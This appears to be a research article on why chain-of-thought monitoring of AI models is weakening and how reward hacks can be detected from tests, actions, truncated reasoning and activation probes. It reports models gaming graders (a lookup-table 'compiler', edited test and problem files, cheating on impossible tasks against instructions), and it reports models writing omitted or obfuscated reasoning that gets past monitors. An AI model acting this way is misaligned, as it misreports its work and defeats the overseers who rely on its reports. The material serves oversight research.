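This is a problem for overseers because the main purpose of pretraining is better prediction. A developer can decide not to loop a block of layers or feed vectors back to the model, but is unlikely to choose to pretrain a model badly. An ordinary transformer with readable tokens can therefore become harder to monitor just by getting better at prediction.

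The effect of extra layers is harder to isolate. Deeper models usually also have more parameters and more training, and often better data. All of this can lower perplexity, so in a comparison of existing models, some gains that appear to come from depth would actually come from pretraining. A cleaner experiment would train models with the same data, compute and number of parameters but different numbers of layers, and then compare their no-CoT capability at similar perplexity. The deeper models would still have to be narrower to keep the number of parameters the same, so even this experiment wouldn't isolate depth perfectly.

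Sheffield and colleagues suggested that Astra might be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. If the time horizon grew in proportion to depth, a 6-minute horizon would rise to between 12 and 18 minutes, well short of Astra's 40. Depth alone would explain the jump only if the horizon grew roughly as depth to the power of 2.7, assuming Astra is twice as deep, or 1.7, assuming it is three times as deep. These figures are only illustrative, since OpenAI hasn't published Astra's number of layers and the 6-minute model may not be the right baseline. They do show that either ability rises steeply with depth or the change in architecture needed some help from pretraining to produce the whole increase.

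### Controlling what the reasoning looks like

An overseer can use no-CoT capability to judge what a model can leave unwritten. Controllability is about the reasoning the model does write, because a model that can easily follow instructions about its chain of thought might also be able to keep incriminating material out of it.

In March 2026, OpenAI and academic researchers introduced CoT-Control, a set of tests that measure how often a model's written reasoning follows instructions about its form or wording. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with one such instruction, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid a word central to the problem, or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of attempts in which the reasoning complies.

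The results were encouraging at the time. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports scores between 0.1% and 15.4% for then-current frontier models. Models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives the example of GPT-5.2, which researchers told to avoid the word "XOR". It used the word several times, wrote that this was a mistake, and then used it four more times.

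The Decoder also gives a higher maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model was already about a year old, which may be why OpenAI's range for current models excludes it. The same models scored much higher, between 37.8% and 69.3%, when the instruction applied to their final output. They could generally follow this kind of instruction but had trouble applying it to their reasoning.

Larger open models had somewhat higher controllability scores, while longer reasoning lowered them. Reinforcement learning also lowered them, by more than a factor of ten in one small model trained on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four percentage points.

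Within six months, the results looked very different. The table includes scores from both the March work and Astra's system card.

| Model | Length of reasoning | Share of attempts that followed the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750–1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750–1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
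| GPT-6 Astra | 750–1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

The top two rows aren't directly comparable with the others. Ten thousand characters of English is roughly 2,500 tokens, and longer reasoning is harder to control. The last three rows use the same range of lengths, so the rise from 1.7% to 60.9% isn't due to Astra's shorter reasoning. OpenAI found the increase on all three question sets in its comparison and for all eight kinds of instruction.

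Two examples from the card help explain what such a score means. In one, the researchers told Astra to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. It did so throughout, but its equations and solution steps were still readable, so a monitor could follow the reasoning. In the other, they gave it a trivia question and told it to think about anything else. Astra described a sunlit desk and answered correctly. A monitor would have learned nothing from that text, though Astra probably only had to recall a fact.

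High controllability may partly reflect high no-CoT capability, because a model that doesn't need the text to reach its answer can write whatever it is instructed to write. OpenAI found that the two had risen together, but it is still investigating why controllability increased.

The company is "fairly confident" that it didn't put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning text by grading it, which could have explained the change in controllability, and "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain it either. Controllability rose markedly during Astra's reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened in previous models, whereas it fell in the small mathematics model in March. More reinforcement learning won't necessarily keep controllability low, so an overseer should measure it at several points in a run.

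OpenAI's November study likewise found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. It is less obvious why model-generated data has this effect. One possibility is that text written by earlier models contains many examples of careful instruction-following, and a new model learns to apply some of them to its own reasoning.

These results make Astra's architecture a less complete explanation for the decline, but they don't rule it out as a partial cause. Some architectural changes improve no-CoT capability, which rose along with controllability. The evidence about the causes in Astra's case also comes from the company that built it, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison without access to its training runs.

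### How well monitors did on Astra

The system card also includes more direct evidence. OpenAI ran Guan and colleagues' monitorability evaluations on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor for both. OpenAI varied what the monitor could see and compared average g-mean² scores.

| What the monitor saw | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
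| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the gap in the chain-of-thought scores comes from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short and sometimes empty or nearly empty. Short reasoning tended to omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needed. At medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks, Astra scored lower on almost every test. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of the same length, the gap mostly disappeared.

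The card's phrase "most output token lengths", quoted earlier, applies to the monitor that saw everything. For a monitor that reads only the reasoning, length explains most of the decline. A developer could therefore recover some monitorability by running Astra at higher reasoning effort and paying for the extra computation, but commercial pressure discourages this. In its account of the November study, the Russian business publication Инк lists the wish to reduce computing costs among the causes of less transparent reasoning.

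Longer text didn't help on every test. Astra was still harder to monitor at the same length on a test of destructive actions and on one about a patient's opinion in health questions. In these cases, the researchers' change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained a justification that looked independent of the change.

The test closest to reward hacking uses coding tasks that a model can't complete honestly. When the reasoning was short, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol even at the same length. OpenAI attributes this mostly to where the monitor drew the line between a hack and acceptable work. Astra also tended to describe workarounds in more neutral terms, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called them ways around a constraint. The neutral wording makes hacks harder for a monitor to detect, though OpenAI doesn't consider it necessarily evidence of deliberate obfuscation.

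On the same coding test, Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol with actions alone because Sol's honest attempts included actions that looked like hacks, which caused false alarms. The higher score therefore isn't good evidence that Astra's hacks are easier to see. On two other tests, the improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. These averages don't give an overseer of coding agents enough reason to expect that better action monitoring will make up for the loss of reasoning text.

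OpenAI summarises the causes as a reduced "propensity and necessity" for Astra to put its reasoning into words. The two call for different responses, because training might restore the habit of writing reasoning down, but it can't easily make writing necessary again for a model that has learned to do without it.

### Evidence from outside OpenAI

In December 2026, AISI published its wider findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. In May, AISI had predicted that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened.

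AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is harder to control, and it suggests that long tasks still give monitors some protection against such omissions. The result applies only to models explicitly told to omit content, and AISI's report gives no figures for how often models do so in ordinary use.

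The decline extends to Google DeepMind, which has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job.

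### From the proxies to missed hacks

Neither no-CoT capability nor controllability directly measures how many reward hacks a monitor misses. OpenAI calls them "imperfect proxies", although it expects both to make more capable models harder to monitor. In some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding monitoring. A model that can write its reasoning in alternating capitals may not be able to identify what a monitor is looking for, or may not try to conceal it.

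An overseer would also need to know how often the agent leaves its plan out of the text, and how many of those hacks a monitor can catch from actions alone. In an invented example, an agent commits 100 hacks, 80 of which are easy enough to do without written reasoning. The agent leaves the plan out of its text for 30% of those 80. A monitor catches every hack whose plan is written down. For the rest, the monitor has only the agent's actions and catches 60%, the recall of the action monitor in the experiment by Baker and colleagues.

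| Situation | Hacks with no written plan | Hacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 24 | about 10 |
| All 100 hacks become easy enough to do without writing | 30 | 12 |
| 80 are easy enough, but the agent omits the plan for 90% of them | 72 | about 29 |

If most hacks are already easy, a further increase in no-CoT capability does limited damage. A change in how often the agent writes its plans down matters much more. Neither proxy measures that, because the model can't write in no-CoT tests and is given instructions about what to write in controllability tests. To measure it, a developer has to sample ordinary attempts from the training run, identify the hacks without relying on written plans, and count how many have a plan in the text.

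The balance is different when most hacks take a lot of reasoning. If only 10 of the 100 hacks were easy enough to work out without CoT, and the agent omitted the plan for 30% of those, the monitor would miss about one. If no-CoT capability then grew until the agent could work out all 100 this way, the number missed could rise to 12, even if the agent omitted plans at the same rate. The same increase in no-CoT capability can therefore do almost no harm or serious harm, depending on how hard the training environment's graders are to exploit.

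The 60% recall from actions affects every row of the table. If better tests and action monitors raised it to 90%, missed hacks in the worst row would fall from about 29 to about 7, even if the agent wrote down no more of its plans.

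## Detecting reward hacks from actions, outcomes and test design

Some ways of catching hacks don't depend on what a model writes while it reasons. An overseer would probably start with a second set of tests, because it takes few resources to run and doesn't require guessing in advance how the model might cheat.

### Tests the agent never trains on

*Held-out tests* check the same task as the training tests, but the agent never sees them and they don't affect its reward. An agent that repaired the code should pass both sets, while one that only special-cased the training tests should pass those and fail most of the held-out tests.

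Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built 30 programming tasks this way, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the held-out tests combine features without adding any requirements. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The measure is simple:

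gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The clearest hack came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the expected outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognised each test program and looked up the answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program chose between versions by their visible scores, so it kept the lookup-table version.

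Most gaps have more innocent causes. In one database task, an agent's code passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because it handled each feature in a separate piece of code and the pieces couldn't work together. Zhao and colleagues include such cases in their "reward hacking gap", but they say this agent wasn't deliberately hacking, and they found deliberate exploits to be rare. Weaker models had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap also grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. A large gap on a long task may therefore just result from poor engineering.

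A change in the gap during a training run is more informative. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at each of three points in a run. At the start it doesn't hack, and for every nine correct solutions there is one honest mistake that passes the visible tests but fails the held-out ones. Suppose this ratio stays the same. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Point in the run | Pass visible tests | Pass both sets | Gap | Expected honest mistakes | Unexplained |
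|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400 | 360 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Middle | 600 | 450 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| End | 900 | 360 | 540 | 40 | 500 |

By the end, the overseer has a list of 540 attempts that passed only the visible tests. About 500 of them are probably hacks and the rest honest mistakes, but the results don't show which are which. The estimate also depends on the ratio staying constant. If the tasks became harder during the run, honest mistakes would become more common and the overseer would overestimate the hacking. Still, the training score peaks when the agent is solving fewer problems than it did in the middle of the run, which is a good reason to investigate.

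In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in a deliberately simple environment. The model has to combine numbers into an expression that equals a target. The problem and the test are in separate files, and the model can edit both. A program can check the expression against the original problem, so the researchers always know the true score. But they trained the models only on the test result.

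Before reinforcement learning, several models were trained on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini. In 1.2% of these examples, o4-mini had hacked without being asked to. After reinforcement learning, one model with 7 billion parameters hacked in 96% of its attempts. Its test score climbed while its true score collapsed, so someone who saw only the training score would have thought the run was going well.

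Real tasks rarely have an exact true score, and hidden tests can share a weakness with the visible ones. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 coding attempts by a small Qwen model and ran 12 hidden tests on each problem. In 150 attempts, the model took a shortcut, such as special-casing, and still passed the hidden tests.

One hack can also disable both sets of tests. The three lines that the BuildTool agent added to conftest.py would skip the held-out tests too if the developer ran them in the repository the agent had edited. Copying only the solution code into a clean environment prevents this. It's harder to keep the two sets from overlooking the same things. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that models and the graders that develop alongside them often converge on shared blind spots. Both sets of tests could similarly miss the same hacks if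 one language model writes them.

A developer might respond to a gap by adding harder tests to the visible set. When Zhao and colleagues tried this, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others. A held-out test also stops being an independent check once a developer moves it into training. Repeatedly using the held-out score to choose which version of a model to keep causes a milder version of the same problem.

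### Scoring old attempts with a repaired grader

Once someone finds a flaw in a grader, the developer can fix the flaw and rescore the stored attempts. Any attempt that passed before but now fails depended on the flaw. These attempts can also show when the hack first appeared and how far it spread.

Baker and colleagues used a version of this method when they undid the agent's changes to the tests. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used two other versions in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*. In one maths experiment, the flawed grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer, so they rescored the model's answers with a grader that accepted only the correct one. In another, the prompt disguised the correct answer as the problem's ID number. They replaced that number with a wrong answer and checked whether the model now failed, which would suggest that it had been copying.

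Losing a pass after rescoring doesn't prove that the model meant to exploit the flaw, because a model that gets a negative answer through an accidental sign error would lose its pass too. Rescoring also can't reveal a flaw that nobody has found, so an overseer needs ways to look for hacking in general.

### Tasks that can't be passed honestly

An overseer can give the agent tasks that no honest solution can pass. If the agent passes one, it must have done something the instructions didn't allow, so the overseer doesn't need to estimate how often the agent makes honest mistakes.

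*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made such tasks from two existing sets of coding problems, LiveCodeBench (self-contained programming puzzles) and SWE-bench (real bugs in repositories with many files). A language model changed the tests so that they contradicted the task description. In the *one-off* version, a test that expected f(2) to equal 4 might expect 5 instead. The *conflicting* version keeps the original test and adds the contradictory one, so no ordinary function can pass both.

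The instructions told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the rates are mainly useful for showing how much the results depend on the set-up. GPT-5's results on conflicting tasks varied widely:

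| Change in the set-up | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable problems. Making the tests read-only reduced that performance less and prevented agents from editing the tests, but they could still special-case them. To measure how often an agent cheats in a particular training run, an overseer should therefore evaluate it with the same instructions, tools and access to tests as in the run.

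A fairly small number of impossible tasks is enough to detect an agent that cheats regularly. If an agent would cheat on 5% of them, the chance that it cheats on none of 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. But the results don't give its cheating rate on ordinary tasks, where it can also earn the reward honestly.

The developer should also exclude these tasks from the reward. Rewarding an agent for passing an impossible task would reinforce cheating. Penalising the agent for passing is risky too, because it might learn to recognise impossible tasks and behave well only on those.

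A model may sometimes pass the altered tests without cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the few solutions that still passed mostly seemed to be code written to handle unexpected cases. Faulty tasks can also cause false alarms, so the researchers discarded the 8.8% of one-off SWE-bench tasks in which either the original fix or the unchanged code passed the altered tests. They couldn't check LiveCodeBench this way because it has no standard solutions.

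Even a valid impossible task doesn't always show what the agent intended. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a database tool from using outdated option names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take precedence. The model supported both names and gave the outdated one precedence, citing "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

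Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) use a related design in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They plant detectable hacks in command-line tasks so that software can check whether an agent used one. Use of a planted hack is the evidence, so evaluators don't have to treat every pass as suspicious. They also test whether a warning in the prompt prevents only the hacks it describes or others too. The software doesn't check for flaws that the designers didn't plant, so an agent could still exploit one undetected.

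### Reading only the code and commands

An action monitor can look for any kind of hack in the agent's ordinary work. Zhao and colleagues report that language model judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did on EvilGenie, a benchmark that lets agents tamper with tests.

The simplest action monitor compares files before and after the attempt. In Countdown-Code, a model can hack only by changing the test or the problem, so comparing those two files with their originals catches every hack. Khalifa and colleagues found that reducing the reward for these hacks brought the hacking rate of their most susceptible model below 20%, while its true score continued to improve. This penalty doesn't depend on the model's reasoning text.

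It matters which files the program compares. The 7-billion-parameter model rewrote the test in nearly all its hacks. A 3-billion-parameter model never edited the test and instead changed the target number in the problem file to one it could reach. Checking only the test file would have caught nearly all of the first model's hacks but none of the second's. When the researchers gave their trained models ordinary coding problems, the models often hacked in another way, by copying answers from the visible tests into their solutions.

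Language models can look for a wider range of hacks. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,632 hacks by three frontier models in 331 command-line environments, along with 2,352 legitimate attempts. GPT-5.4 gave each attempt a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The researchers also had it score versions with the reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of hacking, and versions with all the agent's commentary deleted.

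The table gives *AUC* (area under the curve) and recall at a 5% false-positive rate. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean attempt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column applies the recall figures to the invented run of 10,000 attempts with 500 hacks. In every row, the judge would also raise 475 false alarms.

| What the judge saw | AUC | Recall | Hacks missed out of 500 |
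|---|---|---|---|
| Commands, outputs and original reasoning | 0.97 | 82% | 88 |
| Commands, outputs and rewritten reasoning | 0.95 | 62% | 191 |
| Commands and outputs only | 0.92 | 44% | 280 |

Without the reasoning, the judge misses about three times as many hacks as it does with the original text, even though the drop in AUC looks small. An overseer who can check only a limited number of flags should therefore ask for recall at a low false-positive rate.

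However, the top row exaggerates the value of reasoning text. The agents hacked because the researchers had told them to, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) points out that the judge could see that instruction in the original transcripts. The two lower rows leave the instruction out. Between those two rows, the figure drops from 62% to 44%, though the rewriting had already removed the most incriminating statements. Hacks that an agent learns by itself during training may also look different from hacks it carries out on request.

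Hacks by GPT-5.4 were easier to detect from actions (AUC 0.95) than hacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro (AUC 0.88).

Belenky and colleagues tried the same task with a much smaller detector of about 14 million parameters. When they trained and tested it on transcripts that included the reasoning, it caught 83% of hacks at a 5% false-positive rate. A second version, trained and tested without the reasoning, caught only 23%. This version did best on hacks in which the agent searched for the checking program or for stored secrets. The hacks it missed consisted mostly of commands that list, open and search files, which honest agents use all the time.

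Adding the actions-only detector to the full detector helped little. On a sample containing 167 hacks, the full detector caught 143, and the actions-only version caught 7 more but added 43 false alarms. The actions-only detector's low recall may be partly due to its size, because GPT-5.4 caught 44% of hacks from actions on a slightly different selection of the same data.

A detector's accuracy also depends on whether its training labels count failed hacks as hacks. For example, an agent that deletes a failing test gets no reward if another test still fails. Jiang and colleagues found that detectors trained to recognise only successful hacks had AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65 on attempted ones, in tasks with editable tests. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tended to score attempted hacks as less suspicious than clean work, probably because its training data labelled failed tampering as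 clean. Detectors trained to recognise all attempts, successful or not, had AUCs between 0.96 and 0.998.

### Longer work is harder to check

Judging from code and test results can work well when the programs are short. In the HACKTRACE study, GPT-5.4 labelled attempts using the problem, the original and final tests, the finished code and the test results, without any reasoning text. A person, helped by a language model, checked 305 attempts without seeing GPT-5.4's labels and agreed with them in 97% of cases. But each attempt had at most three turns of 600 tokens, and GPT-5.4 saw the results of the hidden tests.

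Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that cheating is harder to detect in larger projects. Their monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where the agent works across many files. These monitors could also read the agent's commentary, so monitors given only code and commands might do worse. Length may not be the only cause of the gap, because the SWE-bench tasks are also more realistic and leave more room for plausible excuses. Bercovich and colleagues' 44% doesn't show the effect of length, because they don't separate their results by it.

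Long attempts also cause a statistical problem for a monitor that checks each step separately. If it wrongly flags one clean step in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 5% of clean attempts with 50 steps but 39% of those with 500. To reduce the 39% to 5%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one clean step in 10,000, and the stricter threshold would make it miss more hacks. A monitor that reads the whole attempt at once avoids this problem but must find a few suspicious lines in far more material.

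Very long tasks also give agents more time to find flaws. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take agents many hours, describes several exploit attempts that took more than 30 or 40 steps. In one, the agent attacked the process that builds the finished program. Agents tried to exploit the grader at least once in 15 of the 20 audited tasks. No exploit earned a reward, so counting only successful hacks would have missed all of these attempts.

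These attempts used 5–45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task, a difference an overseer can measure without reading anything. A pass that used unusually few tokens is therefore worth checking, although the agent may have found a legitimate shortcut. For a looped model, the overseer should count loops as well as tokens.

### Testing how early a model could earn its reward

A hack can be cheap even when the model writes a lot of reasoning. Wang and colleagues' effort test, which they call TRACE, is designed for this case. It assumes that a model usually hacks because exploiting a flaw is easier than doing the task, so the model should be able to earn the reward long before it finishes its written reasoning. The test has five steps:

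1. Take an attempt and cut its written reasoning at several points, for example after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
2. At each cut, insert the marker that ends the reasoning and force the model to answer immediately.
3. Score the forced answers with the same grader that training uses. For maths, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut and averaged their rewards. For code, they took one program and normally used the share of tests it passed.
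4. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning that the model kept, and measure the area under this curve.
5. Compare the area with the average for the same model before reinforcement learning. If it is larger, flag the attempt as a hack.

If R(p) is the average reward when the model has only the first share p of its reasoning, the score is

A = ∫₀¹ R(p) dp.

This is the area under a different curve from the one behind the AUC of a monitor. A high A means that the model needed little of its reasoning to earn the reward. An invented example with five cutting points shows the difference:

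| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Hack | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the test would flag only the hack, even though both attempts earn the full reward at the end and their reasoning could look equally careful.

In Wang and colleagues' leaked-answer experiment, the model could copy the answer from the problem's ID number without doing any maths. It still wrote out a calculation, sometimes reached a wrong result, and then changed it to match the leaked answer, which a monitor might mistake for an honest correction. But when the researchers cut the reasoning short, the model could already give the leaked answer. The length of the reasoning didn't reveal the hack, because it changed in much the same way whether or not a model hacked.

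When every maths problem contained a leaked answer, the effort test reached an F1 score close to 1, compared with about 0.7 for a reasoning monitor based on Qwen2.5-72B. On coding problems with leaked solutions, the test scored 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored below 0.1. The test also did better than reasoning monitors when only some of the training problems had a flaw, scoring above 0.8.

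These are large differences, but F1 scores wouldn't carry over to a run where hacks are rare. The monitors were also much weaker than today's best models, and the flaws were artificial. In one coding experiment, the grader accepted any program containing the word "else".

The test can also help find flaws that nobody has noticed. Wang and colleagues trained a model on data in which about a quarter of the problems contained a leaked answer. They divided its attempts into two groups by effort score and asked a language model how the groups differed. The language model identified the ID numbers as the flaw, but it missed the flaw when they grouped the attempts by the reasoning monitor's verdicts instead. Real flaws may leave less obvious patterns, but an overseer could use this approach to decide which environments to inspect.

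The test is weak against hacks that take a lot of reasoning, because the model can't earn the reward early. It might therefore miss many of the 30-step exploits in *SWE-Marathon*. Reasoning monitors do better with such hacks. When Wang and colleagues disguised the leaked answer as a calculation, the model had to work it out in writing, and the larger monitor could detect this.

Honest work can also produce a high score. A model may be able to answer an easy problem before it finishes reasoning, or it may guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. This will probably become a bigger problem as models get better at answering without a chain of thought. A model like Astra could earn the reward early in its reasoning without hacking, so a threshold taken from the model before reinforcement learning would be too low. Wang and colleagues suggest recalibrating the threshold on problems known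 to have no loophole. If the original model already hacked, its average score would set the threshold too high, and the test would miss hacks.

Using the effort score as a penalty in training could make it stop detecting hacks. Wang and colleagues expect that a model would learn to hack in a way that earns the reward only after the full reasoning, though they haven't tested this. The method also requires the model to write some reasoning that can be cut short. In one coding experiment, the smallest model stopped writing any, so the researchers left it out of the results.

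### Cutting loops or continuous thoughts

Wang and colleagues mention continuous thoughts as one reason that reasoning monitors may stop working, but they cut only written text. An overseer could try to extend their method to latent reasoning, as described below, but this extension is untested.

For a looped model such as Huginn, the overseer could repeat a task with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 loops per token and plot the reward against the number of loops. If the model earned the reward with very few loops, it might be using a shortcut. For a Coconut model, the overseer could stop the model after its first few continuous thoughts, insert the marker that switches it back to text, and score its answer.

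The curve would be harder to interpret than the one for written reasoning. Huginn needed far fewer loops for HellaSwag than for school maths, so a high reward after a few loops may only mean that the task is easy. A low reward could also be misleading. A model that has always used six continuous thoughts might fail after two because it has never had to answer that early. Huginn would be a better model to test first, since its developers varied the number of loops during training.

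Comparing the same task with and without a planted flaw would help separate easy tasks from hacks. If the model earned the reward after two loops when the prompt contained a leaked answer, but needed 20 loops without the leak, that would be good evidence that it was using the leak. This experiment could show whether the method works at all. Applying the method to unknown flaws would be harder, because the overseer wouldn't have a clean version of the task for comparison.

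## Detecting reward hacks from the model's activations

Cutting a model's reasoning short can show that the model was able to earn its reward early, but not what it was computing. An overseer with access to the network can examine the computation more directly. They can train a probe that tells reward hacks from legitimate work based on the model's activations, or translate the activations into words and read those in place of a chain of thought.

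Neither method requires the model to write down its reasoning. But so far, researchers have tested probes for reward hacking on ordinary models that produce text. Good results there don't show that a probe would work on a looped model or one that uses continuous thoughts. Only some of the work on translation involves those two kinds of model.

### Training a probe

A *linear probe* takes an activation vector h and computes

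p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The weights w and the constant b come from training, and p is the estimated probability of a hack. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, then w · h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82.

A probe is simple on purpose. A large classifier might work out for itself whether some code is a hack, whereas a linear probe can use only information that the model has already computed and stored in an accessible form. Training one takes five steps:

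1. Collect labelled attempts, with hacks and clean work on the same tasks. Otherwise the probe may only learn which tasks are easy to hack.
2. Choose which layers and which tokens to read. Different layers hold different information, so the usual approach is to try many and compare them on tasks left out of training.
3. Fit w and b so that hacks get high scores and clean attempts get low ones.
4. Set a threshold using clean attempts that the probe hasn't seen. If the team can accept false alarms on 1% of clean attempts, the threshold goes at the score that only 1% of them exceed.
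5. Test the probe on a kind of hack that was absent from its training data, for example by training it on special-cased answers and testing it on skipped tests.

Developers need a monitor mainly for hacks that nobody has thought of, so the last step is the most informative, though it is easy to omit. A probe can perform very well on new tasks and still detect only the kinds of hacks in its training data.

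### How well probes have caught hacks

Jiang and colleagues trained probes on their collection of coding attempts by Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. They used 375 programming problems for training and 315 others for testing. Among the single probes that need no extra pass through the model, the best one scores every token in the model's last turn, using vectors from layers 18 and 24, and averages the eight highest scores. A hack may take up only a line or two, so averaging over all the tokens would dilute it. A version that did this was slightly less accurate.

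They compared this probe with a classifier that used 22 simple features of the finished files, such as the number of deleted test cases and whether the code contained the tests' expected outputs. The table gives the AUC for telling hacks from clean attempts at the same problem.

| Detector | Agent can edit the tests | Tests are read-only | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
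| Features of the finished files | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Several probes plus file features | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The combined detector caught 99% of hacks at a 1% false-positive rate. In the hypothetical run of 10,000 attempts, it would catch 495 of the 500 hacks and raise 95 false alarms, slightly better than the reasoning monitor did in the earlier example.

A check of the files that used very little compute did about as well as the probe overall, and better when the agent could edit the tests. Activations might be more useful for hacks that are hard to see in the finished code. This dataset can't show that, because the labels came from the finished files and the test results, so any hack that left no trace in either was labeled clean.

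The researchers had also invited most of the hacks. They told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only version of the prompt allowed code that recognised the example inputs. A model's activations may be different when it uses a hack it has permission to use than when it uses one it isn't supposed to. Jiang and colleagues therefore collected two more batches without inviting hacks, and applied the probe with the threshold that had given 1% false alarms on the main test set.

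| New batch | Attempts | Hacks | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only tests | 4,000 | 37 | 73% | 0.1% |
| Editable tests | 3,040 | 593 | 82% | 3.0% |

The probe still worked, which is encouraging, but 37 hacks are too few for a precise estimate. The same threshold also produced 30 times as many false alarms per clean attempt in one batch as in the other. At the second batch's rates, the invented run would yield 410 hacks and 285 false alarms, so only 59% of the flags would be correct. An overseer who monitors several environments would need to check the false-alarm rate in each one.

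A probe can also run while the agent is still writing, which could allow a developer to stop an attempt early. Jiang and colleagues' probe had an AUC of 0.79 after a tenth of the last turn, 0.92 after half and 0.99 at the end. The increase could mean that the probe is partly detecting the code as it appears, rather than an earlier plan. The researchers didn't record when each hack began, so they don't claim to have detected hacks in advance.

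Another design, the *self-report probe*, adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" after the attempt. The program fills in "Yes" for the model, and the probe reads the activations at that word. This assumes that an untruthful "Yes" produces different activations from a truthful one. In the same tests, these probes caught 91–93% of hacks at a 1% false-positive rate. They took about 30 milliseconds per attempt, compared with 3 for the probe that reuses activations from the coding.

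*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tested whether a probe still works when the reasoning text is no longer informative. To do this, the researchers reproduced in open models the obfuscation that Baker and colleagues had found in OpenAI's models. They rewarded the models both for succeeding at the task and for getting past a monitor that read their reasoning. They used two environments with planted loopholes. One was based on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems that a model can also solve honestly. In the other, called Largest Island, only a hack could earn the reward.

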